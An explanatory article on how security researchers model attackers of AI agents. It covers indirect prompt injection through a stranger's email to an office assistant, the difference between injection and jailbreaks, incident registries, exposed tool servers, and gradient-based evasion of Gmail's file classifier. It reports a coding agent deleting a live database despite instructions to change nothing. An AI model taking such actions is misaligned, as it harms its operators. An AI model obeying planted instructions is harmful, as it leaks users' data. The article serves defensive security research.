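# Realistic attacker capability assumptions in threat models for AI agents

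## What an attacker model says about an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read outside content and take actions such as sending mail or running code. Anyone who claims that an agent is secure assumes an attacker with particular aims, knowledge, access and resources, and the claim holds only against that attacker or a weaker one. Security researchers record this assumption in a threat model, which sets out what they want to protect, from whom, and under which assumptions. The part that describes the attacker is called the attacker model. Tests of defenses depend on it, as do safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify deploying a system.

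### The agent and its harness

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf. The user states a task in ordinary language. The model picks a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

That surrounding software, called the harness, consists of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools, the permissions, the memory and any filters. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the harness to two functions. The first assembles the text that the model receives at each step from the task, the history so far, stored memory and installed add-ons. The second turns the model's output into an action, and can alter the action, block it or ask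 the user to confirm it. An attacker who can change neither the model nor the harness can still reach the agent through anything the first function takes in.

The running example from here on is an office assistant that reads a company's mail, its calendar and the web, and can send messages. An employee asks it to summarize the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a passage telling the assistant to forward some contracts to an outside address. The model receives the employee's request and the stranger's passage as one run of text. Only inserted markers show who wrote what (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). If the model follows the stranger's instruction, the harness sends the contracts using the employee's permissions.

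The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It traces the problem to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. The danger arises when an assistant can both read and act. An assistant that read strangers' mail but could send nothing might still produce a misleading summary, but it could not leak the contracts.

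Developers train the model to ignore such passages. Christodorescu and colleagues think this is useful but insufficient, because a model's refusals are probabilistic. If a check works 99 percent of the time, an attacker can look for the 1 percent of cases where it fails. The researchers want designers to settle on a realistic attacker model before they build anything.

### Who the attacker is

The stranger in the example is not the assistant's user, which is what distinguishes indirect prompt injection from a jailbreak, though people often confuse the two. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else, and the victim is usually the user. For example, an outsider might send a calendar invitation that makes an office assistant mail out the client list. A jailbreak is an input with which a model's own user gets it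 to break its developer's rules. The harm falls on the developer or on someone outside the conversation, as when an employee coaxes the office assistant into drafting a threatening letter.

The attack text may look much the same in a jailbreak and an injection, since attackers can reuse jailbreak techniques inside an injection, as Vassilev and colleagues note. But the attacker's position differs. A jailbreaker reads every reply and can rephrase at once, while an injector may never learn what the agent did. A company can also close a jailbreaker's account if they abuse the service, but closing accounts doesn't stop a stranger who sends an injection to a well-behaved user.

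The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies injections that arrive through training data or a document store separately, as supply-chain injection. Ruan and colleagues sort threats by the channel the attacker controls: the user's request, outside content, the agent's stored memory or its installed add-ons.

### Goal, knowledge, capability and budget

An attacker model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and budget. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses the first three and recommends adding cost, which is treated here as the budget.

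For systems that generate text or images, the NIST taxonomy lists four kinds of attacker goal: making the system unavailable, making it work wrongly, extracting private information, and getting around limits on its use. An attacker could make the office assistant stall, misreport a meeting, leak a contract or write something its developer forbids. Most research on prompt injection concerns the second kind. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* assigns 30 of 37 works to it, mostly attacks that hijack the agent's actions.

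Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the system, and capability is mainly what the attacker can alter. An attacker can have either without the other. For example, a former employee may remember the assistant's system prompt word for word but be unable to edit it, while a stranger can put a message in the assistant's inbox without knowing which model will read it.

The attacker's budget covers money, computing time, the number of attempts and how much risk of detection the attacker can accept. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), who present *AutoPI*, a method for generating test attacks automatically, observe that every failed attempt outside the laboratory is a chance to get caught. An attacker who can try a hundred messages on a private copy of the assistant is therefore in a far better position than one who must send all hundred to the same company.

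### Four levels of access

Papers often compress knowledge and capability into a single label. Four labels cover most of the ground.

| Access level | What the attacker has | What it would mean for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's weights (its learned parameters) and the means to compute with them | The attacker runs the same model at home and refines a message against it before sending anything |
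| Query-only | The ability to send inputs and see outputs, with no view inside | The attacker types requests to the assistant, reads the replies and tries again |
| Data-only | The ability to alter some data that the system reads or learns from, and nothing else | The attacker sends an email or edits a web page, and waits |
| Physical | The ability to alter objects, scenes or hardware that the system senses or runs on | The attacker posts a doctored letter that the mailroom scans into the inbox, or tampers with the server |

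White-box access covers only the model. Anyone can download an openly released model's weights, but the weights don't include the system prompt, tool list and filters that a company adds, so a paper has to state separately what the attacker knows about the harness.

Query-only and data-only access differ in how much feedback the attacker gets. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes attackers who reach their target only through an unwitting victim and so cannot adjust to its responses. It calls this the hardest position to attack from. The sender of a single malicious email is in roughly that position. Physical access can resemble data-only access, except that the attacker's input must still work after passing through a camera, scanner or microphone. It can also let the attacker bypass the data and attack the machine directly.

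NIST's list of capabilities is finer in several places. For generative systems Vassilev and colleagues name four:

- *training data control*, the ability to insert or modify examples from which the model learns;
- *query access*, the ability to submit inputs to the running system;
- *resource control*, the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model takes in while running;
- *model control*, the ability to change the model's parameters.

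Data-only access thus covers both corrupting the text a model will later be trained on and sending text to a deployed model, for example by emailing an office assistant. These attacks require different skills and different amounts of patience, and a defense against one may do nothing against the other. Query access varies with how much the attacker can control the generation settings and whether the system returns only text or also the probabilities behind it. The NIST taxonomy also separates knowledge of a model from the ability to change it. It treats white-box, gray-box and black-box as descending levels of knowledge, and model control as a capability. For example, a customer who retrains a hosted model through a public interface changes its weights without seeing them. NIST's "white-box" is also broader than the table's, because it requires full knowledge of the system, including its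 training data.

For predictive systems, which classify or forecast, the list has six entries. Training data control, model control and query access appear again. The other three are *testing data control* (altering the inputs that a finished model receives), *label limit* (a restriction that stops the attacker from choosing the labels on the training examples) and *source code control* (altering the learning algorithm's code or the third-party libraries it uses). Source code control matches none of the four labels, although a tampered add-on for the office assistant would be similar.

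The four labels give more information than NIST's taxonomy in one respect, but neither list has an entry for physical access, even though the taxonomy's introduction mentions stop signs misread as speed limit signs and people misidentified because of their glasses. The taxonomy also leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity, so it doesn't cover an intruder who logs in with a stolen administrator password. None of the four labels fits that intruder either.

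### Two meanings of "black-box"

Many papers use an older term, "black-box", for an attacker who cannot see inside the model. In work on agents, the term specifies very little beyond whether the attacker has the model's weights.

Hofer and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who sends queries to a hosted model and gets text back, but knows the agent's whole design: its prompt templates, tool descriptions and tool-call format. They treat knowledge of the particular victim as a separate axis, ranging from an attacker who knows the user's exact request and details such as file names to one who must write a single injection that works across many requests.

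*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes much less, in a setting it calls strict black-box. The attacker knows neither the user's request nor which defense is running, if any, and learns only whether the planted text worked. The justification is that someone who diverts payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that failed. The attacker does know the general families of published defenses and can use a leading language model to draft candidate texts.

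*AutoPI* also describes its method as black-box. Its attacker never reads the system prompt and does not know the defenses, but it receives the user's current task in advance. After every attempt, it also gets the transcript, including the agent's tool calls and what the tools returned. The benchmark *On Task, Off Track* (2026) also uses the term "black-box" but goes further, giving the program that writes the injections the user's request, an example of an acceptable result and the criteria for judging the outcome.

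In the office assistant example, the attacker in *AutoDojo* sends a message and watches their own inbox. The attacker in *AutoPI* sees what the employee sees before and after the attack. Neither fits neatly into the table, because both can only plant data but also get feedback on it, which data-only access doesn't allow.

In the experiments of Hofer and colleagues, injections written without knowledge of the user's task worked at least as well as those tailored to it. The experiments covered only one set of simulated workplaces and did not measure how much an attacker gains from reading transcripts. Damianakis and Psounis say that their setting favors the attacker and that their figures do not estimate real-world risk.

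This confusion predates AI agents. Suya and colleagues collected 164 attacks described as black-box and found that the assumptions behind them varied widely. Some papers reported that a new attack beat an older one that had less information, and the advantage could disappear once both had the same information. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) notes that much of the black-box literature also lets the attacker know the model's architecture. The meaning of "realistic" varies too. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defense, uses the term for an attacker without inside knowledge, while its adaptive attacker knows the agent and its defense completely. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead judges realism by capability, and objects to the assumption that attackers can rewrite the agent's surroundings at will.

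Hofer and colleagues justify their well-informed attacker by Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its design. For an agent, this means that security should not depend on hiding the system prompt, the tools or the defense, though passwords and keys may stay secret. Whether every evaluation should assume an attacker that strong is disputed.

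### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated test. After each run, a program might check whether the office assistant sent the forbidden message.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the stated test for success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that "attack success" means different things across studies and even within a single study. Language models give varying answers to the same input, so an attack may work on one run and fail on the next. If a researcher counts a case as broken when at least one of several tries succeeds, more tries raise the rate even though the attack hasn't improved. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that, for jailbreaks, a stricter rule that discounts prompts that got through by luck can sharply lower the rate.

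Suppose an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance that every try succeeds is *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 20 percent and *k* is 10, the first chance is about 89 percent and the second is practically zero.

Published results show the same spread on a smaller scale. The stronger of the two attack methods that Hofer and colleagues tested had a success rate of about 5 percent against GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and 30 percent when four independent attempts were allowed. Which rate applies to the office assistant depends on how many messages the attacker can send.

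## What is known about real attacks and real access

There are two kinds of evidence about how many messages a real attacker can send and what that attacker knows beforehand. Incident records show what attackers have done to deployed agents, while surveys and network scans show what outsiders can reach, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Neither draws on a random sample, so the figures may not be representative.

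### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. They merged 115 duplicates so that each event has only one record.

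The registry includes only events with at least one source that the curators could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation establishing what happened. The curators set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. One curator settled the labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, checked all 487 records. This check could catch mistakes, but it could not measure how often two people would agree independently. A quotation proves only that a claim appeared in a source, and the curators did not try to reproduce the events.

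The most useful distinction for judging attacker models is between realized harm and demonstrated attacks. Realized harm means that a real party suffered a consequence. An attack is demonstrated if researchers have shown that it works, even if on a live commercial product, without harming a real victim. For example, the harm is realized if a stranger's email makes the office assistant send real contracts to a competitor, but the attack is only demonstrated if a researcher gets the same result with a test account. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, counts as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer.

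The split follows the way each event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A finder disclosed a flaw responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers published a demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All records | 487 | 184 |

More than half of the registry's records (285) are responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, and only 5 of these involve realized harm. In one of the five, a demonstration ran code on 16 people's machines without their consent. The registry therefore contains far more evidence that attacks can work than that criminals are using them.

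Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products and gains if agents look dangerous. They declare this as a conflict of interest that bears on what they collected and how they labeled it. They planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not running when they froze the data. However, they repeatedly warn readers against turning their counts into risk scores, which would be the obvious way to use the data to sell the company's products.

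### Why 24 percent is not a risk rate

The main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. It excludes driverless vehicles, cases in which the AI was only the target, and cases in which a person acted on the AI's output. Of these records, 81 (24 percent) involve realized harm, but that share is not an estimate of how likely an attack on an agent is to hurt someone.

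Calculating a risk rate requires a denominator such as the number of agents in use, tasks run or attacks attempted, and the registry has none of these. The 24 percent figure is a share of public records, and the number of records depends on who publishes. If researchers had published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would have fallen to 19 percent without any agent becoming safer.

One independent research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realized harm to 31 percent, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent. Each record counts equally, whether it describes one deleted database or a malware campaign with thousands of victims.

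Comparisons within the registry have the same weakness. Realized harm appears in 54 percent of the main records on fully autonomous systems and 8 percent of those on assistants. However, 76 of the 83 assistant records came from disclosures and demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the data cannot separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of how events came to light.

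### Harm without an attacker

The 92 failures without an attacker include destructive commands and posts the agent published without being asked. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. An attacker model does not cover such events, and a benchmark built around attackers will not test for them.

Kumar and colleagues show this with InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for indirect prompt injection. It pairs 17 tools a user might call with 62 attacker cases, giving 1,054 tests. In each test, a tool returns text that contains an attacker's instruction. The team compared the tests with the registry's 12 attack surfaces, which are mostly kinds of deployment, and found that the tests covered three: enterprise assistants (434 tests), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). This mapping depends on the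 team's judgment of which products the test tools resemble. InjecAgent's makers set out to test injection, so the benchmark doesn't cover failures that happen without an attacker, and an agent could pass every test but still delete a database during ordinary work.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. It kept the 199 that could be verified and in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm. Of the 72 incidents that did harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker and 2 were prompt injections. Of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 88 had an attacker and 76 were prompt injections.

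The two catalogs differ on how much real harm involves an attacker. In the registry's main population, 44 of the 81 realized harms came from attacks in the wild, while Wang and colleagues found an attacker in only 10 of 72. Part of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Wang and colleagues put ten attack campaigns known from threat reports in a separate group and excluded harm caused by a malicious owner or by the vendor's own infrastructure. Timing may also matter, because in their data incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with one rose only from 50 to 59. Their labels were also assigned by language models, and when another model relabeled the 72 harmful incidents, it labeled six differently on whether an attacker was present.

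The team also rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, in 108 versions, and ran five current models on them. In incidents originally caused by an untrusted instruction, the models did harm in 0 to 28 percent of runs, depending on the model. In incidents with no attacker, they did harm in 20 to 31 percent. Many recorded injections evidently no longer work well on newer models, but these runs used a fixed attack text, which a live attacker could have rewritten after each failure.

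### How attacks drop out of the record

Two recorded cases are weak evidence that prompt injection does almost no harm, because harm can go unnoticed or unreported. A copied contract is harder to notice than a deleted database because the original stays in place. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between an event and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's scope.

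If the office assistant forwards the contracts to a stranger, the company may never notice. If a rival later undercuts its prices, managers may suspect an employee, and the logs may be gone by then. Even a company that works out what happened may prefer not to report it. An incident must pass all six filters to reach the database, so if half of the incidents reaching each filter passed it, only one in 64 would be recorded.

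Failed attacks are even rarer in the records, because few companies report attacks they stopped. Incident counts therefore cannot show what fraction of attacks succeed.

Much of what becomes public about incidents depends on the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examines the AI Incident Database, a general public catalog of harm from AI, and notes that its entries come almost exclusively from English-language media and reflect reporting habits more than the frequency of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. The bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public excitement about AI produces more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. It suspects that underreporting far outweighs overreporting.

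Vendors influence which flaws reach responsible disclosure. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting a vulnerability. Only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Where policies addressed the matter, 71 percent accepted reports of prompt injection and 27 percent accepted reports of jailbreaks. A researcher who finds an injection is thus more likely to have somewhere to report it than one who finds a jailbreak, which may be one reason injections are so common in disclosure records.

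Published accounts can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared their 253 records with the most detailed sources available and corrected details in 76 of them, usually a number, a date or a model's name. The sources contradicted two more records. In one of these, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to a headline, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

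### What incident reports leave out

An investigator reconstructing an attacker model from an incident needs to know what the agent could do, what the attacker could access and which defenses were running. Public sources rarely include this information. In the Agent Incident Registry, 390 of the 487 records have no information on whether any safeguard worked, and the field for the agent's tool privileges is "unknown" in every record.

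In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) fault incident reporting for relying on public data, which leaves out details such as an agent's written reasoning and browser history. They want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request.

Their framework mainly concerns accidents. For attacks, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, gathered the views of 23 experts and drew up a longer list. They would have a report record:

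- every message, and where each piece of outside data came from;
- everything the agent read from or wrote to memory;
- the tools it could have used, and the calls it actually made;
- the freedom it had by design, and the freedom it exercised at the time;
- whose identity and permissions it was using, and who had delegated the task.

With such a record, an investigator could tell whether the office assistant leaked the contracts because of a stranger's email, a tampered add-on or a false memory planted weeks before. These causes imply attackers with quite different access. But the list describes the agent much better than the attacker. It omits what the attacker knew in advance and how many earlier attempts failed, the assumptions on which papers differ most.

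European law will fill only part of the gap. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, under rules that take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify entries for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. An attacker could also corrupt an agent's memory gradually over more than six months, by which time the earliest logs may have been deleted. Under the Act's duty to report serious incidents, a company need not report that an outsider compromised its agent unless qualifying harm follows.

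Fuller incident reports also carry risks. A compromised agent might alter its logs, and an attacker might provoke an incident to make the victim disclose confidential details. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists basic questions that remain open, including what incident reports are for and which ones should be mandatory.

### What outsiders could reach before agents

Incidents reveal only access that someone used and someone else noticed. Grosse and colleagues instead asked practitioners what access outsiders had. Between April and July 2023, they recruited 271 people who worked with AI through social media, professional chat groups and direct messages to answer an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions. They did not send it to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so the answers describe machine learning before agents.

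| What a third party could reach | Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |
| The model's inputs, by sending queries | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| The training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |

The most common combination, at 32.8 percent, gave outsiders access to both queries and outputs. Another 25.1 percent gave outsiders no access to anything. In 7.4 percent of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but not see the results, which is close to the position of a stranger who emails the office assistant and gets no reply. The remaining respondents gave other answers or none.

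Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the assumptions in published attacks. Of 40 papers on stealing a model by querying it, 25 described attacks that needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12 percent of respondents reported a limit in that range. Most allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. In 13 of 16 papers on corrupting training data, the attack altered 10 to 30 percent of the data, while fewer than 11 percent of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources. The team concluded that research is often too generous to the attacker.

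All six kinds of attack in the study were possible against some respondents' systems, and about 16 percent allowed unlimited queries. Indirect access was also broader than the table suggests. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, one in ten took more than three-quarters of it from public sources, where an outsider might alter it. Nearly half of all respondents built on someone else's model. The sample leaned toward Europe and North America. Practitioners could report only the access they knew about, so a real attacker may have had more.

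### What outsiders can reach in agents

No later survey repeats these questions for agents, but *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It draws on 306 survey responses from people building agents, with a focus on 86 systems in production or pilot use, and on interviews with 20 development teams. Seventeen of those 20 teams ran their agent on a closed model, whose weights an outsider could not simply download. White-box access therefore looks uncommon for agents too, at least in this small group.

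Query access is harder to judge because people other than an agent's users can also put text in front of its model. Employees were the main users of 52 percent of the deployed agents, and external customers were the main users of 40 percent. But a stranger who can't type requests into an internal office assistant can still email it if they have its address.

The survey's figures on data intake suggest this exposure but do not measure it. Twenty of 29 systems retrieved confidential data, and ten took in persistent public data. The published totals do not include the overlap between the two groups, which could be anywhere from one system to ten. Twenty-six of the 29 systems drew on databases, but the published results do not include who could write to them. A database of customer complaints, for instance, contains text written by strangers. Pan and colleagues were studying engineering practice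 rather than security, and they caution against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence.

Some developers limit potential damage by restricting what the agent can do. Six of the interviewed teams allowed only read operations, and three confined the agent to a sandbox or simulation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 61.7 percent of surveyed software practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9 percent said the same of email or other personal information. These are stated intentions from a different group, and they contrast with the 20 of 29 systems that already retrieve confidential data. Vendors' own documents do little to clarify actual practice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries.

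Network scans avoid the weaknesses of self-reporting. Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet, about 41 percent of which exposed their tools without a login. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations and seemed to hold nothing sensitive, but one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records.

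*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a smaller scan, from July 2026, in which 91.8 percent of 414 servers lacked OAuth, a standard login scheme. That figure may overstate how many were open to everyone, since a server can require a secret key instead, as 29 percent of those in the larger scan did. Such figures also go out of date quickly, as 41.6 percent of the servers confirmed in one run were gone three days later. Neither scan measured how many working agents depend on these servers. But an outsider who finds an open server can call its tools directly, without having to fool a model, so no defense against prompt injection would stop them.

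## Attackers who can see inside the model or its software

A white-box attacker has the model's weights, so they can run it privately on any input, as often as their computing resources allow, and read every intermediate value as well as the final answer. Some attackers don't need this access. For example, an outsider who finds an open tool server needs no knowledge of the model behind it.

### Weights, harness and defense

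A "white-box" attack on an agent can mean that the attacker knows the model's weights, the harness or the defense, and an attacker can know any one of these without the others. An attacker who has the weights can test attacks on the model in advance and calculate which changes to a message would shift its output. One who knows the harness knows what will surround their message, which tools the agent has and which actions need a person's approval. One who knows the defense knows what a filter looks for and can revise the attack to get past it.

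For example, a former employee who set up the office assistant knows the harness and probably the filter, but never had access to the weights if an outside vendor hosts the model.

Researchers use "white-box" as loosely as "black-box". *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares definitions from published attacks on machine learning. In one paper, a white-box attacker knows the model's design, parameters and training data. In another, a white-box attacker has no access to the training data, and a third paper calls nearly the same attacker "gray-box". The "box" is also usually the model alone, although real attackers face the whole system around it. Apruzzese and colleagues propose dropping the term and stating, for each component, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero.

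### What gradients give an attacker

Weights are useful to an attacker mainly because they yield gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes. For each number in the model's input, it gives the direction and rate at which some chosen quantity would change if that number rose slightly. Against the office assistant, the attacker might choose a quantity *L* that falls as the model becomes more likely to call the mail tool. For a small change *δ* to the input *x*,

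*L*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *L*(*x*) + ∇*L*(*x*) · *δ*

where ∇*L*(*x*) is the gradient. The attacker picks the change that lowers *L* the most, applies it, and calculates again. Without the weights, they would have to estimate the slopes by changing one number at a time and watching the output, which takes about a thousand queries for an input of a thousand numbers. With the weights, a single backward pass through the model gives all the slopes at once.

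Text is harder to attack this way because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. A widely used method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements, but it still has to run the model on a sample of them to pick the best.

A gradient is also accurate only near the input the attacker computed it for. If the company's system prompt differs from the one the attacker assumed, the gradient differs too, and a message tuned to the wrong prompt may fail. Weights alone therefore help an attacker less against an agent than against a bare model.

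### The search for real attackers who use gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022 to see whether anyone outside research attacks systems this way. The database then held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. When they presented the work in February 2023, they said they had found no evidence in the database of a real incident that relied on gradients.

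They then turned to a security company that runs a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers and passes the pages it cannot classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022, these included 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of the screenshots to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers. The pages they discarded were merely unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

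The 100 phishing pages used simple tricks, and some used several. Twenty-five changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades. The researchers concluded that attackers probably preferred these tricks because they take less effort than computing gradients. But they conceded that "we cannot make such claims with certainty", since an image optimized with gradients can look like one made by an educated guess.

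Another weakness of the sample is that it came entirely from pages the detector was unsure about, which would have excluded any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses the 100 pages, overstates the result by describing the full set as over 9,000 phishing sites that evaded the detector. The original study reported only that the detector was uncertain about them.

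Facebook's spam defenses, which the same paper describes, suggest another reason attackers might not use gradients. The defenses have four layers, which look for automated behavior, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content. Academic attacks usually target the kind of classifier found in the last layer. A spammer with that classifier's weights would still need to get past the other three layers, and spammers typically can't tell which layer blocked them. One of the paper's authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, so this is an insider's description rather than an independent test.

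Expertise can also substitute for inside knowledge. In a 2021 contest, contestants modified ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors that they could query but not inspect. The winning pair had planned to build a replica of the detectors and attack that, but this would have taken too many queries, and the contest rewarded using few. They instead used their knowledge of how web pages work, and finished with 320 queries after 42 days. The third-place contestant, who worked alone, needed 608 queries but only 12 days.

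Academic research concentrated on deep learning and images. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defenses against them. Of those 88, 78 covered only deep learning, 63 percent used images in their tests, and only about a fifth experimented on real machine-learning systems.

Later papers have not overturned the 2022 finding. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues write in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) that very few real adversaries have used gradients to cause harm on a production system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the 2022 team's view that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks on network intrusion detectors.

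*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse et al.) collects 32 AI security incidents, many of which happened because someone neglected ordinary security practice. Some gradient-based attacks could still have gone unreported. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* argues that researchers, who work mostly in laboratories, have little insight into how real attackers target AI systems.

### Published weights in Gmail's malware filter

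Nasr and colleagues found a system in which an attacker would have had good reason to use gradients. Running the most thorough malware scanners on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first checks files for known signatures and then routes each one to a scanner specialized in its type. One of the routing tools was Magika, a neural network that ran in Gmail with the same weights Google had published. An attacker who could make Magika mistake a PDF for another type of file might avoid the PDF scanner.

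Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers first attacked 1,130 files of 113 types without checking whether the altered files still worked. They then repeated the attack on seven common formats, changing only bytes they could alter without breaking the file.

| What the attacker had | Bytes changed | Magika fooled |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed weights, with no need to keep the file working | 5 | 90% |
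| The deployed weights, with the file still working | 13 | 90% |
| One self-trained copy of the model | 10 | 35% |
| Many self-trained copies, against the final defense | 50 | 20% |

These rates measure only whether Magika misidentified the file. To test the whole pipeline, the team got Gmail's permission and sent a malicious PDF between accounts they controlled, and it arrived. They had picked a sample that popular antivirus scanners missed and modified it to get past older file-type tools. They had also removed the .pdf extension, because Gmail appeared to send anything with that extension straight to its PDF scanner. A recipient might hesitate to open a file without an extension, although this one opened normally on one version of Ubuntu Linux.

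The simplest fix is to retrain the model and keep the new weights private. This gives limited protection because attacks often transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another that does the same job. The attacker trains a substitute on similar data, uses its gradients to build an input, and sends that input to the real system. Attacks built on a single substitute succeeded 35 percent of the time with 10 changed bytes, and searching for changes that fooled several substitutes at once raised the rate considerably.

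Nasr and colleagues tried several other defenses. Hiding which bytes the model read made it harder to transfer attacks from substitute models, but attackers who trained enough substitutes got their success rate back above 90 percent. Attackers could also save computing time by sending probe files to work out roughly which parts of a file the model read. Training the model on attacked files made it resist small changes, but at the strongest setting its accuracy on ordinary files dropped from 99 percent to below 90 percent.

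The defense that Gmail adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses only one round of AES, a standard encryption method, because more rounds destroy too much of the pattern the model needs. The researchers tested it against an attacker who knew the method, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, and had trained 512 substitute models with different keys. An attacker could still succeed with both the key and the private weights, or with a very large number of queries.

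### Open weights and open harnesses

These figures come from a model that sorts files into 113 types, so they don't measure how often a malicious email tuned on one language model would work on another. But for agents, too, it matters how closely the attacker's model matches the victim's. If the office assistant uses an openly released model unchanged, the match is exact. If the company has trained that model further on its own data, the attacker has only a similar model and must rely on the attack transferring. If the assistant runs a closed model, as most of the production agents studied by Pan and colleagues did, the attacker has to start from a different model.

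Attackers with access to open weights don't have to use gradients. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested open-weight models with black-box attacks, using another language model as the attacker, and identified weakness to attacks spread over several turns of conversation as a vulnerability to fix. Anyone could try similar attacks on a closed model. Criminals can also download an open model to help write their attacks, but they learn nothing from its weights about the agent they are targeting.

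When a closed model runs in an open-source harness, attackers can read the software but can't compute a gradient through the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found safety controls ranging from almost none to several layers. It reports that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, background sub-agents can't ask the user for permission, so the software refuses any action that would require it. An attacker who knows this can predict which actions will fail and which will go ahead without a permission prompt.

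### The Claude Code leak

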